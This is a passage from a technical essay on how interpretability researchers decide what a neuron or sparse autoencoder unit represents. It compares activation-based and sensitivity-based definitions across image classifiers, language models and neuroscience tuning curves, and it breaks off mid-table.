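This cut-off is low. If the neuron is above its threshold at 0.5 percent of positions and the concept also covers 0.5 percent, only 7.7 percent of each region has to overlap the other for the score to reach 0.04. The activation threshold also puts common concepts at a disadvantage. If a concept covers 20 percent of the pixels, even a neuron that exceeds its threshold only on that concept can't score above 0.5/20 = 0.025. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks, and they report that changing the cut-off affects the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

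People usually agree with the automatic labels, at least in later layers. For neurons that people had already interpreted, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, but only 37 percent in the first. They accepted 91 percent of human-written labels in the last layer and 82 percent in the first. Bau and colleagues also rotated the activations of the last convolutional layer at random, which mixes the neurons but loses no information. The rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80 percent, which is good evidence that the labels describe something about individual neurons.

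The method's results depend on the dataset, because a neuron that detects an unlisted concept scores badly. *Network Dissection* needed images with hand-labelled regions, but *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) used a separate segmentation network to locate concepts. According to Feucht and Bau, the later version raised the share of activations above the threshold to 1 percent and found neurons that fire on planes, heads and fur.

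### Two questions behind one label

Calling a neuron a "snout neuron" suggests both that it fires when there is a snout and that there is a snout when it fires. A neuron's hit rate is how often it fires when the feature is present, and its purity is how often the feature is present when it fires. A list of top examples gives information only about purity, and only at the highest activations.

Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, where $a$ is 1 if a photograph shows a dog's snout, $b$ is 1 if it shows grass, and each is otherwise 0. Of 100,000 photographs, 2,000 show a snout, and 1,500 of those also show grass. The neuron fires only on the other 500. Every top example shows a snout, so the purity is 100 percent, but the hit rate is 25 percent because the neuron does not fire on three quarters of the snout photographs. If we count whole photographs instead of pixels, the IoU is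 500/2,000 = 0.25, about six times the cut-off for a detector.

Labels in real networks can also have the opposite problem, leaving most of a neuron's strongest firing unexplained. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, measured how well Network Dissection's labels matched neurons' strongest activations in ResNet18, another image classifier. On average, a neuron's strongest activations overlapped the labelled concept in 58 percent of the images that contained it, but only 14 percent of the images with such strong activations had any overlap with the concept. In the rest, the neuron may have fired at something else or next to the concept.

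Gale and colleagues compared several measures of selectivity in AlexNet, using 721,536 correctly classified images. One of them compares the average activation for a class, $\mu_A$, with the average for everything else, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

The snout neuron averages 0.25 on snouts and zero elsewhere, so it scores a perfect 1 on the measure that compares averages. Its informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is only 0.25. Gale and colleagues found that comparing averages made neurons look more selective than they were, as did measuring the share of a neuron's top 60 images that belong to one class. Even the most selective neurons had low hit rates, many false alarms or both. The same was true of neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had called object detectors.

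They conclude that the hidden layers of such networks don't learn object detectors. That conclusion depends on the features they tested for, which were whole object classes. A perfect snout detector, scored as a detector of a single breed, would have many false alarms and would miss dogs photographed from behind. But their results are a good reason not to call a neuron a detector based on 60 images.

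Hit rates can also be low in language models. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured something close to the hit rate for units of sparse autoencoders. They call it "sensitivity", but they don't mean the effect of changing a feature. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activate a unit, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the unit. Of 1,347 units that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

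In a blind test, people rated 79 percent of the new texts that had failed to activate a unit as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent for further real examples, so the failures were probably not due to poor texts. One known cause is that these autoencoders are trained to keep few units active, so a unit for mathematics may not fire on algebra because a more specific unit fires instead. Most units scored well, but the test covered only the 2,061 of 10,000 sampled units that fired often enough and still responded to shortened versions of their own examples.

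### Below the top of the range

Network Dissection uses only the strongest 0.5 percent of a neuron's activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's nonzero activations into five clusters, from weakest to strongest. For each cluster, they searched for the best-matching formula of three concepts joined by "and", "or" or "and not".

La Rosa and colleagues grouped the activations of each of 128 ResNet18 neurons into five clusters by strength. For 93 percent of the neurons, the weakest cluster matched no specific concept. Its labels were formulas such as "black or blue or grey", which untrained networks also produced. The proportion was 37 percent in the second-weakest cluster, 1 percent in the third and zero in the two strongest. This supports the activation definition's requirement that a neuron fire *strongly*, because weak firing in a ReLU layer usually doesn't correspond to a specific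 concept.

The overlap scores alone would have suggested the opposite, since the average IoU was 0.27 in the weakest cluster and 0.09 in the strongest. Weak activations and a few common colours both cover much of an image, so they overlap even if the neuron responds to nothing in particular.

Above the weakest range, the label often changes with the level of activation. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85 percent of neurons to be polysemantic over the full range, though they warn that such judgements are subjective. An earlier study using only the highest activations had found 31 percent. Some increase is inevitable, since five labels offer more chances of a mismatch than one.

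Even this "full range" excludes zeros, so the analysis would omit the 1,500 photographs in which grass reduces the snout neuron's activation to zero.

Work on language models also suggests that the level of activation matters. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that a neuron's activations for a given concept roughly follow a bell curve. In the neurons most relevant to the concepts, the curves for different concepts have distinct averages and overlap little, while in the least relevant neurons they overlap heavily. A medium activation could then indicate one concept and a high activation another. A definition with a single threshold would either count both concepts without distinguishing them or count only the second.

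Descriptions based on top examples also become less useful for lower-ranked activations. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) instead split a neuron's weights into components that each point towards a small set of related words, then combine descriptions of the components. A language model judged which of two descriptions better explained an activation in Llama 3.1 8B. For activations ranked 100 to 500, the new descriptions won 63 to 69 percent of comparisons against the strongest method based on top examples. They were also clearly ahead in that range of a simpler method that combines top examples with the words a neuron's weights point towards, but the two were nearly tied for the top 100. Even these "moderate" activations are high, since rank 500 in a sample of 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) is within the top 0.025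 percent.

### Several labels for one neuron

Most automatic methods give each neuron one label, which can't be right for a polysemantic neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives each neuron five labels. PRISM averages the neuron's activation over each text excerpt and samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent by this average. It groups these into five clusters by meaning, and a language model labels each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts.

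The researchers score a label by having a language model write ten texts that match it, then comparing the neuron's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a matching text activates the neuron more than a random one, so a label no better than chance scores 0.5. The table gives the average scores for about 60 neurons or autoencoder units in each model.

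| Model | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, average label | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 Small, autoencoder units | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, autoencoder units | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the first column, but it gives PRISM five attempts and the competing methods one. PRISM's average label does about as well as the best competitor on GPT-2 XL and worse on the other three. If each label named something that activates the neuron, the average should be high too. The scores for autoencoder units may be too low, because these units often don't activate on either text and the formula as written gives no credit for ties.

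*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports that stronger activations were easier to describe, as in Avrahamy and colleagues' comparisons. In its appendix, the best label scored 0.85 for GPT-2 XL when the excerpts came from the top quarter of activations and 0.69 when they came from the lowest quarter.

PRISM also measures polysemanticity by how similar a neuron's five labels are. One neuron that earlier work had called possibly monosemantic received very different labels. In a small study with seven people and eight examples, human ratings mostly agreed with the measure. But different labels can also result from poor labelling. For Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron's labels were often hardly more alike than labels picked at random, and the average label scored 0.52, barely above chance. The similarity measure can't distinguish whether the model's neurons are extremely polysemantic or many of the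 labels are wrong.

### Testing the scores themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 measures of how well a label fits a neuron. An example in the paper uses six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets.

| Label | Purity | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
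| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Purity can't distinguish "pet" from the overly broad "animal", and the hit rate can't distinguish it from the overly narrow "dog". Only IoU singles out the right label. (Oikarinen and colleagues call purity "recall" and the hit rate "precision", while Gale and colleagues use the words the other way round. The first group treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's firing, the second treats the firing as a prediction of the class.)

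Their two sanity checks generalise this example. One randomly removes half of the correct concept labels from the data, and the other adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones. A reliable measure should give a lower score after either change, and Oikarinen and colleagues required this for more than 90 percent of neurons. Only five measures passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Most of the others failed because they are unreliable for neurons that rarely fire.

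AUROC and the difference in average activation, the two kinds of measure PRISM uses, failed the first check. When half the labels were removed, they dropped noticeably for only 53 and 60 percent of neurons, respectively, so they can't reliably show that a label is too narrow. That may be acceptable for a single PRISM label, which is meant to cover only part of what a neuron responds to. The more serious gap is that no score measures whether the five labels together cover everything the neuron responds to.

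Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer, to test whether each measure ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored highest, at 0.88, and purity alone scored 0.67. Correlation's score dropped to 0.66 when half of the test inputs were taken from those that activated the neuron most, a common shortcut. A good measure must pass these tests, but passing them isn't enough. IoU passes, but that doesn't justify a cut-off as low as 0.04.

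### Strong negative activations

In layers without a ReLU, a list of the highest activations misses the negative half of the strong responses. La Rosa and colleagues also examined such a layer in DenseNet161. The middle cluster, which contains the activations near zero, matched no specific concept 95 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the most negative and most positive clusters. Strongly negative outputs thus matched specific concepts as often as strongly positive ones.

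Gerstner and Schütze found interpretable examples among the gated neurons of OLMo-7B. They looked for the strongest positive and negative outputs in 20 million tokens of the model's training text. One neuron promotes the word "when" if its output is strongly negative. This happens if the model's intermediate state contains time-related words but not yet "when". Many of the neuron's most negative outputs occur at the word "at", in places where "at once" would fit. Its positive outputs suppress "when", so a researcher who collected only the highest activations would miss that the neuron also promotes the word.

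For many of the neurons Gerstner and Schütze examined, outputs of one sign were much larger than those of the other, and often easier to interpret. They chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers, so the cases don't show how common such neurons are. Avrahamy and colleagues compared four ways of describing gated neurons and chose one that describes positive and negative outputs separately. PRISM uses only positive activations, even in Llama, which may be one reason for its low scores there.

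Recordings also suggest that models with smooth activation functions use the negative range more than models with ReLUs. Kong and colleagues selected neurons for their unusual pre-activations. In Pythia, which uses the GELU, these neurons' deviation from a bell curve was concentrated below zero, but this was less so in OPT, which uses the ReLU. The deviation grew during the Pythia models' training, as did their accuracy on a grammar test, but this correlation is weak evidence by itself because many things improve during training.

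An easy remedy is to keep two lists of top examples, one for positive activations and one for negative, but features that close a neuron's gate would appear on neither.

### Inhibitory and correlated features

A neuron with high purity and a high hit rate on new photographs of the same kind is good enough for sorting them. Finding out which features the neuron depends on is harder, even with a good measure such as correlation.

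Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 photographs show grass. The snout neuron's activation then has a correlation of 0.50 with snouts and −0.04 with grass, although grass silences the neuron in three quarters of the photographs with snouts. The correlation with grass is weak because the neuron is silent on nearly all photographs, with or without grass. Any other feature that occurs in 20,000 photographs, but in none of the 500 that activate the neuron, has the same correlation. Underwater scenes could be such a feature, even though they have no effect on the neuron.

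A researcher who suspected that grass inhibits the neuron could look at just the 2,000 photographs with snouts, and would find the neuron silent in exactly those with grass. Recordings can therefore suggest inhibition, but only to someone who already has an idea of what to look for. And if the photographs with grass were all taken outdoors and the others indoors, daylight would explain the silence just as well. As with snouts and collars, only editing the photographs could show which of the two is responsible.

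## What changing a feature or a neuron shows in trained networks

To find out whether grass silences the snout neuron, a researcher can remove only the grass from a photograph and record the neuron's activation. This tests the sensitivity definition directly. To test whether the network uses the neuron, the researcher can keep the photograph the same, change the neuron's activation and record the network's output. This is a separate question, because a neuron can be sensitive to a feature without affecting the output, as the nine detector is when its outgoing weights are set to zero.

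### Input pairs that differ in one feature

A matched pair is two inputs that are identical except for one feature. Such pairs are easier to make from text than from photographs. In *BLiMP* (2019), a collection of English sentence pairs for testing language models, one sentence in each pair breaks a grammatical rule that the other follows. A script generates the sentences by filling templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Some of the sentences are implausible, but in those cases both sentences in the pair are, so implausibility can't explain a difference between them.

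In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) used matched pairs of sentences to search Llama 3.1 8B for sparse autoencoder units that respond to linguistic features, such as the passive voice, similes and politeness. For each of 145 features, they created 50 sentences that contain it and edited a copy of each to remove the feature.

Jing and colleagues averaged the difference between a unit's activations on the two versions of each sentence and kept the quarter of units with the largest average differences, ignoring sign. For these units, they calculated "sufficiency", the probability that adding the feature switches on a unit that was off, and "necessity", the probability that removing it switches off a unit that was on. The best units for English syntax averaged 0.79 for sufficiency and 0.87 for necessity. The lowest averages, for Chinese morphology, were 0.61 and 0.70. These are large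 effects, but the units were chosen for scoring well on these pairs, so new sentences would probably give lower figures.

The first step follows the sensitivity definition because it ignores the sign, so it finds units that a feature inhibits. The second step follows the activation definition and discards those units, since a unit that the passive voice switches off scores poorly on both probabilities.

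Hardy and Padó (2026) also leave out such units in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* They looked for units that detect grammatical errors in six language models, and ranked them by how much more they fire on BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences than on the matched grammatical ones. They call this a "sensitivity score", but they selected only the units with the highest positive scores. A unit that stops firing when there is an error would have a strongly negative score, even though errors affect it just as much. Matched pairs don't require this restriction, because the difference between two activations shows inhibition as clearly as excitation if the researcher looks at both ends of the ranking.

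### Edits that change too much

Jing and colleagues required each edit to be as small as possible and to preserve the meaning of the sentence, but these rules can conflict. One of their examples removes the passive by replacing "is eaten" with "eats". If nothing else changes, "the fish is eaten" becomes "the fish eats", which changes the meaning. Another example turns "I like these books" into "I like these book", which removes the plural but also makes the sentence ungrammatical, so a unit that reacts to the edit may be responding to either change.

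*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) states that pairs differing in only one concept are hard to construct. It uses word pairs for 27 concepts. Even a pair such as "adding" and "adds" differs in spelling and frequency as well as grammar.

A second edit can serve as a control. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with prompts that test subject-verb agreement. Changing the subject in "the key near the doors" to "keys" calls for a different verb, while changing the distractor, "doors", to "door" doesn't. A unit that tracks the subject's number should respond only to the first edit, but one that responds to any plural noun will respond to both. The original and edited prompts have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions. Ten templates, 40 subject nouns and 20 distractor nouns, each in the singular and the plural, give 32,000 prompts.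 The paper selects units on one set of templates and words and tests them on another, which prevents the inflated scores that come from using the same sentences for both.

Artificial sentences can still give misleading results. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) found in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* that tests with matched pairs can suggest errors that a translation model doesn't make in normal use. They recommend building pairs from machine-generated text, which is closer to what the model produces when it translates. For a ReLU neuron, the pairs must also contain something that excites it. Removing grass only from photographs without snouts would wrongly suggest that grass has no effect on the snout neuron.

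### Selective neurons and ablation

The second kind of experiment has a longer history in image classifiers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether a network depends more on neurons that respond mainly to one class of image. They measured this class selectivity with a formula that Gale and colleagues also tested. It takes the difference between the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most and its average for all the other classes, and divides it by the sum of the two averages. The score is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if the neuron fires for only one class. Morcos and colleagues then set each neuron's activation to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images increased. In the convolutional networks, they set it to zero at every position in the image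 at once.

In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, so selectivity hardly predicted the damage. In networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less harm. Depth may explain part of this negative correlation, since selectivity increased with depth and removing neurons did more damage in early layers. But early layers taken separately also showed a negative relationship, while later layers showed none.

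The selectivity formula follows the activation definition, so it can miss a strong dependence. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for nine classes and 0 for the tenth. Its highest class average is 1 and its average over the other classes is 8/9, so its selectivity is about 0.06, even though it distinguishes the tenth class perfectly. Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the class from the activation. If the classes are equally common, this neuron has the same mutual information as one that fires only for the tenth class. The results were similar, so the link between selectivity and importance isn't weak just because the formula ignores inhibition.

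They point out that they did not test features smaller than a class. Their results, like those of Gale and colleagues, therefore provide little evidence about detectors for features such as snouts.

Ablating a single neuron may do little harm if other neurons carry the same information, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) note in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They cite work in which ablating many neurons together suggested that selectivity helps. They also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which ablating selective neurons lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, so overall accuracy can hide effects on particular classes.

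Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation by changing how the network was trained. They added the average selectivity of the neurons to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. In ResNet18, trained on the Tiny ImageNet photographs, an $\alpha$ of −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and below 0.10 it was worse. In a network for CIFAR-10, the penalty cut selectivity to about a twentieth and reduced accuracy by about 2 percent. Encouraging selectivity did much more harm. At an $\alpha$ of 5, the accuracy of ResNet18 fell to about 25 percent.

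A network could lower the penalty without losing selectivity by spreading it over combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too, except in the last layers, where they changed little. So networks can classify images well with few class-selective neurons. But this doesn't show that the selective neurons in an ordinary network are useless, since a network trained with the penalty may solve the task differently. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs.

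### Testing written explanations of neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used observation and intervention to test neuron labels that GPT-4 had written from top activations. The labels covered about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The researchers sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose labels scored best (the top 0.6 percent).

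For the observational test, another language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. The neurons fired on 64 percent of these examples (the hit rate). Huang and colleagues also collected text on which the neurons fired, and only 50 percent of it fitted the labels (the purity). A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not in one about Thursday.

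The hit rate is a more serious problem than the low purity. Any activation above zero counted as firing, and weak activations often don't match any specific concept, which lowers purity. But even with this lenient threshold, more than a third of the examples that should have activated the neurons did not.

GPT-4 gave high scores to labels with these errors because it scored each label on only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5 percent, so the mistake would almost always go unnoticed.

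For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues used tasks in which the answer depends on the labelled concept. For example, a model given "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2024. They replaced a neuron's activation in this prompt with its activation in "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001.

They never found a single neuron that could change the answer in this way. They also ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept, and tested groups of increasing size. On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, except for neurons for numbers. Ranking neurons by how strongly they fired on words for the concept and how little they fired on other words worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons by this ranking accounted for 80 percent of the causal effect.

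Activation is therefore informative about use when researchers measure it on a suitable set of inputs. The failure of the GPT-4 ranking is mainly evidence against the labels. Individual neurons that fail the test may still play a role, because passing requires a neuron to determine the answer, and a neuron that contributes a hundredth of the evidence can't.

### Detecting a concept and steering the output

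In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) wanted each unit in a sparse autoencoder to affect later layers in a way consistent with the inputs that activate it. Studies that check both often find a mismatch.

Jing and colleagues took some of the units they had found with matched pairs and set their activations to 10 or to zero while the model generated text. GPT-4o judged whether the text contained more or less of the feature. Raising the activation of a politeness unit made the text more polite in 60 percent of trials, against 32 percent for random units, and setting it to zero made the text less polite in 44 percent, against 20 percent. But setting past-tense units to zero reduced the use of past tense in only 48 percent of trials, against 44 percent for random units, and setting simile units to zero reduced similes in 48 percent, against 52 percent for random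 units. Jing and colleagues conclude that all the features they tested show clear causal effects, which is too strong a claim given the results of setting units to zero. They suggest that other units compensate when one is missing.

Hardy and Padó's error units affected the output, but rarely in the specific way expected of an error detector. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the 15 highest-scoring units raised the average log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, as it should if the units penalise errors. However, it also raised the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences by 0.23, while removing random units lowered both by about 0.02. The units seem to influence the likelihood the model assigns to sentences in general.

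Hardy and Padó required that removing the units make errors more likely, leave correct sentences almost unchanged, and affect errors more than correct sentences. All three conditions were met in the same layer, with statistical significance, for only one of 13 grammatical phenomena in GPT-2 and for none in the other five models. Hardy and Padó acknowledge that the relevant units may be spread over several layers, or that their score may have missed them.

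Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured a unit's input and output roles separately in Gemma 2. They used the unit's outgoing weights to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the unit's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the unit in the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to produce a token from the list.

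Few units had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores tended to be high in early layers and output scores in late layers, while units in the middle layers often scored high on neither. One unit that fired on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it eventually made the model repeat "school". Another unit, which promoted "hair", had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

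A unit with an input score of zero may still detect something, because the score only counts tokens that the unit both fires on and promotes. The hair unit, for example, may fire reliably in contexts where "hair" is a likely next word. Arad and colleagues therefore show that what a unit fires on often differs from what it promotes, not that units good for steering detect nothing well.

The distinction is useful for steering. On the steering benchmark AxBench, Arad and colleagues kept only units with an output score of at least 0.1, which raised their average result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. These are improvements of 86 and 21 percent over their unfiltered results. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement because they compare with the lower scores reported in the AxBench paper. Putting the instruction in the prompt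 instead scored about 1.07 in both cases.

Other comparisons also suggest that how well a unit detects a feature is a poor guide to how useful it is for steering. Across 90 sparse autoencoders, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a rank correlation of only about 0.30 between how interpretable the units were and how useful they were for steering. After the researchers selected the units best suited to steering, the correlation fell to around zero. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the units whose activations correlate most with a behaviour doesn't give the best control over it.

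These results are evidence against the common inference that if a unit represents a concept, by either the activation or the sensitivity definition, it must be a good place to change what the model does with that concept. They do not refute either definition.

### Separable activations and partial suppression

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared how well neurons in language models and units of sparse autoencoders distinguish concepts by firing at different levels. For each concept $i$ of $k$ concepts, they estimated the distribution $f_i$ of a neuron's activations. With $M$ as the average of these distributions and $H$ as entropy, a measure of spread, their score is

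$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

This is a normalised Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The table gives the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, whose "neurons" here are the components of the state that one layer passes to the next.

| Concepts | Neurons | Autoencoder, 16,000 units | Autoencoder, 65,000 units |
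|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Fereidouni and colleagues interpret higher scores as greater monosemanticity, but the score is an imperfect measure of it. A neuron that outputs about 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four news topics gets the maximum score of 1, although its activation carries information about all four. A neuron that outputs about 2 for sports and about 1 for each of the other three topics, with no difference among those three, gets only 0.64. They also assign a score of 1 whenever all of a neuron's activations belong to one concept, which may favour autoencoder units because they fire rarely.

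Like the sensitivity definition, the score doesn't depend on whether a concept raises or lowers the activation. It compares different texts rather than matched pairs, so correlated features can distort it, as with snouts and collars.

The researchers then tried to remove one concept from the model's predictions without harming the others. Full masking zeroes the neurons that fire most for the concept. Their method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), estimates the probability that a given activation comes from the concept and reduces the activation by that fraction, so a probability of 0.8 leaves a fifth of it. APP doesn't change activations far from the concept's usual range.

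In the next table, the selective drop is the loss of accuracy on the target concept minus the average loss on the other concepts. A rise in perplexity means the model predicts text in general less well.

| What changes | Method | Selective drop, parts of speech | Perplexity increase, parts of speech | Selective drop, news | Perplexity increase, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Full masking | 0.115 | 22.87 | 0.096 | 16.91 |
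| Neurons | APP | 0.224 | 0.57 | 0.347 | 0.39 |
| 65,000 units | Full masking | 0 | 1.71 | 0.602 | 4.76 |
| 65,000 units | APP | 0.302 | 0.34 | 0.601 | 0.23 |

Partial suppression (APP) was usually more selective than full masking and always did less harm to the model's general predictions. The two methods nearly tied on accuracy for news topics with the autoencoder, but this is misleading because the selective drop in the model's confidence was 0.442 for APP and 0.006 for full masking, which lowered confidence in all topics by about the same amount. APP worked better on autoencoder units than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while full masking did so in 19.

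This is further evidence that the level of activation matters. A neuron can fire strongly for one concept and also carry information about others, so setting it to zero removes that information too. Fereidouni and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.77 between separability and how selectively partial methods removed a concept. But each data point is one combination of model and dataset, so the correlation doesn't show that more separable neurons within a layer matter more for the output.

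### When an intervention creates its own effect

Changing an activation can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. For example, to compute their output score, Arad and colleagues add ten times the largest activation found in the prompt. Huang and colleagues' swaps are less likely to create such a state because each replacement value comes from a real input, although its combination with the other activations may still be unusual. When neurons are set to a constant, the choice of constant also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, though the average might seem the more natural value.

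Sparse autoencoders introduce another problem because they reproduce a layer's activations only approximately. If a researcher changes one unit and passes the autoencoder's version on to the next layer, the output also reflects everything the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe a remedy that adds only the intended change to the original activations $h$:

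$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the units' activations before and after the edit, and the matrix $D$ translates them back into the layer's activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend edits that should have no effect, random edits of the same size, and measurements of behaviour that the edit shouldn't affect.

Even a carefully controlled edit can work through a route that the network doesn't normally use. The survey describes such a case from Makelov and colleagues. To illustrate, suppose neuron $u$ is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but doesn't affect the output. Neuron $v$ strongly affects the output, but is zero on all ordinary inputs. On those inputs, the sum of the two tracks the concept perfectly.

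The researcher now takes an input without the concept, where $(u, v) = (0, 0)$, and changes only its component along the direction in which $u$ and $v$ increase equally. They set that component to its value on an input with the concept, where $(u, v) = (1, 0)$, which gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. The output changes because $v$ is now active, so the network appears to use this direction to represent the concept. The researcher could catch this mistake by recording $v$ on ordinary inputs, where it is always zero.

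## Response strength and sensitivity in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the choice between response strength and sensitivity long before image classifiers existed. A biological neuron sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes. Its firing rate, the number of spikes per second, plays roughly the role of the activation in an artificial neuron. Biological neurons, unlike artificial ones, are noisy, so the same stimulus produces a different number of spikes each time. The amount of noise affects whether a neuron's strongest responses or the steepest changes in its firing rate are more informative.

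### Tuning curves

To study a neuron in the visual cortex, researchers show an animal striped patterns at many angles and plot the neuron's average firing rate against the angle. This plot, called a tuning curve, is typically bell-shaped. Inman (2006), in *Tuning in to How Neurons Distinguish between Stimuli*, gives the example of a cat looking at stripes. Vertical stripes make one set of neurons fire rapidly, horizontal stripes do the same for another set, and diagonal stripes make both sets fire at an intermediate rate.

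Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, describe two ways of reading a tuning curve. The more common one identifies the neuron with the angle at the curve's peak, where it fires most. The other considers how much the firing changes when the stripes turn slightly. The change is largest on the flanks, where the curve is steep, and very small at the peak, where the curve is flat.

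These readings resemble the activation and sensitivity definitions, but they assign the neuron different features. On the peak reading, the neuron represents one particular angle, such as vertical. On the slope reading, it carries information about angle as a variable, and is most informative at angles where it fires only moderately. The slope corresponds to the partial derivative, not to the full effect of a feature's presence. Replacing horizontal stripes with vertical ones can take the neuron from near silence to its maximum, but the slope at the peak doesn't show this effect.

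### Fisher information

Whether a change in firing is useful depends on how large it is compared with the noise. Fisher information measures this for small changes. A common model of the noise is the Poisson distribution, in which the variance of the spike count equals its average. If $f(s)$ is the average count for stimulus $s$, the probability of counting $r$ spikes is $e^{-f}f^r/r!$, and the logarithm of this probability changes with $s$ at the rate $f'(s)\,(r-f)/f$. Fisher information is the average of the square of this rate. Since the average of $(r-f)^2$ is $f$, the result is

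$$J(s) = \frac{f'(s)^2}{f(s)}$$

This is the squared slope of the tuning curve divided by its height. Squaring removes the direction of the change, as the absolute value does in Plettscher's definition.

For a bell-shaped curve with maximum $A$ and width $\sigma$, the average count at a distance $x$ from the peak is $f = A e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$ and the slope is $-xf/\sigma^2$. The Fisher information is therefore

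$$J = \frac{A x^2}{\sigma^4}\, e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The Fisher information $J$ is zero at the peak and greatest at $x = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, where the neuron fires at $1/e$, or about 37 percent, of its maximum. The table gives values for a neuron with a maximum of 50 spikes and a width of 20 degrees. The last column is $1/\sqrt{J}$, the smallest typical error an unbiased estimate of the angle from this neuron could have.

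| Distance from peak | Average spikes | Slope (spikes per degree) | Fisher information | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50 | 0 | 0 | no limit |
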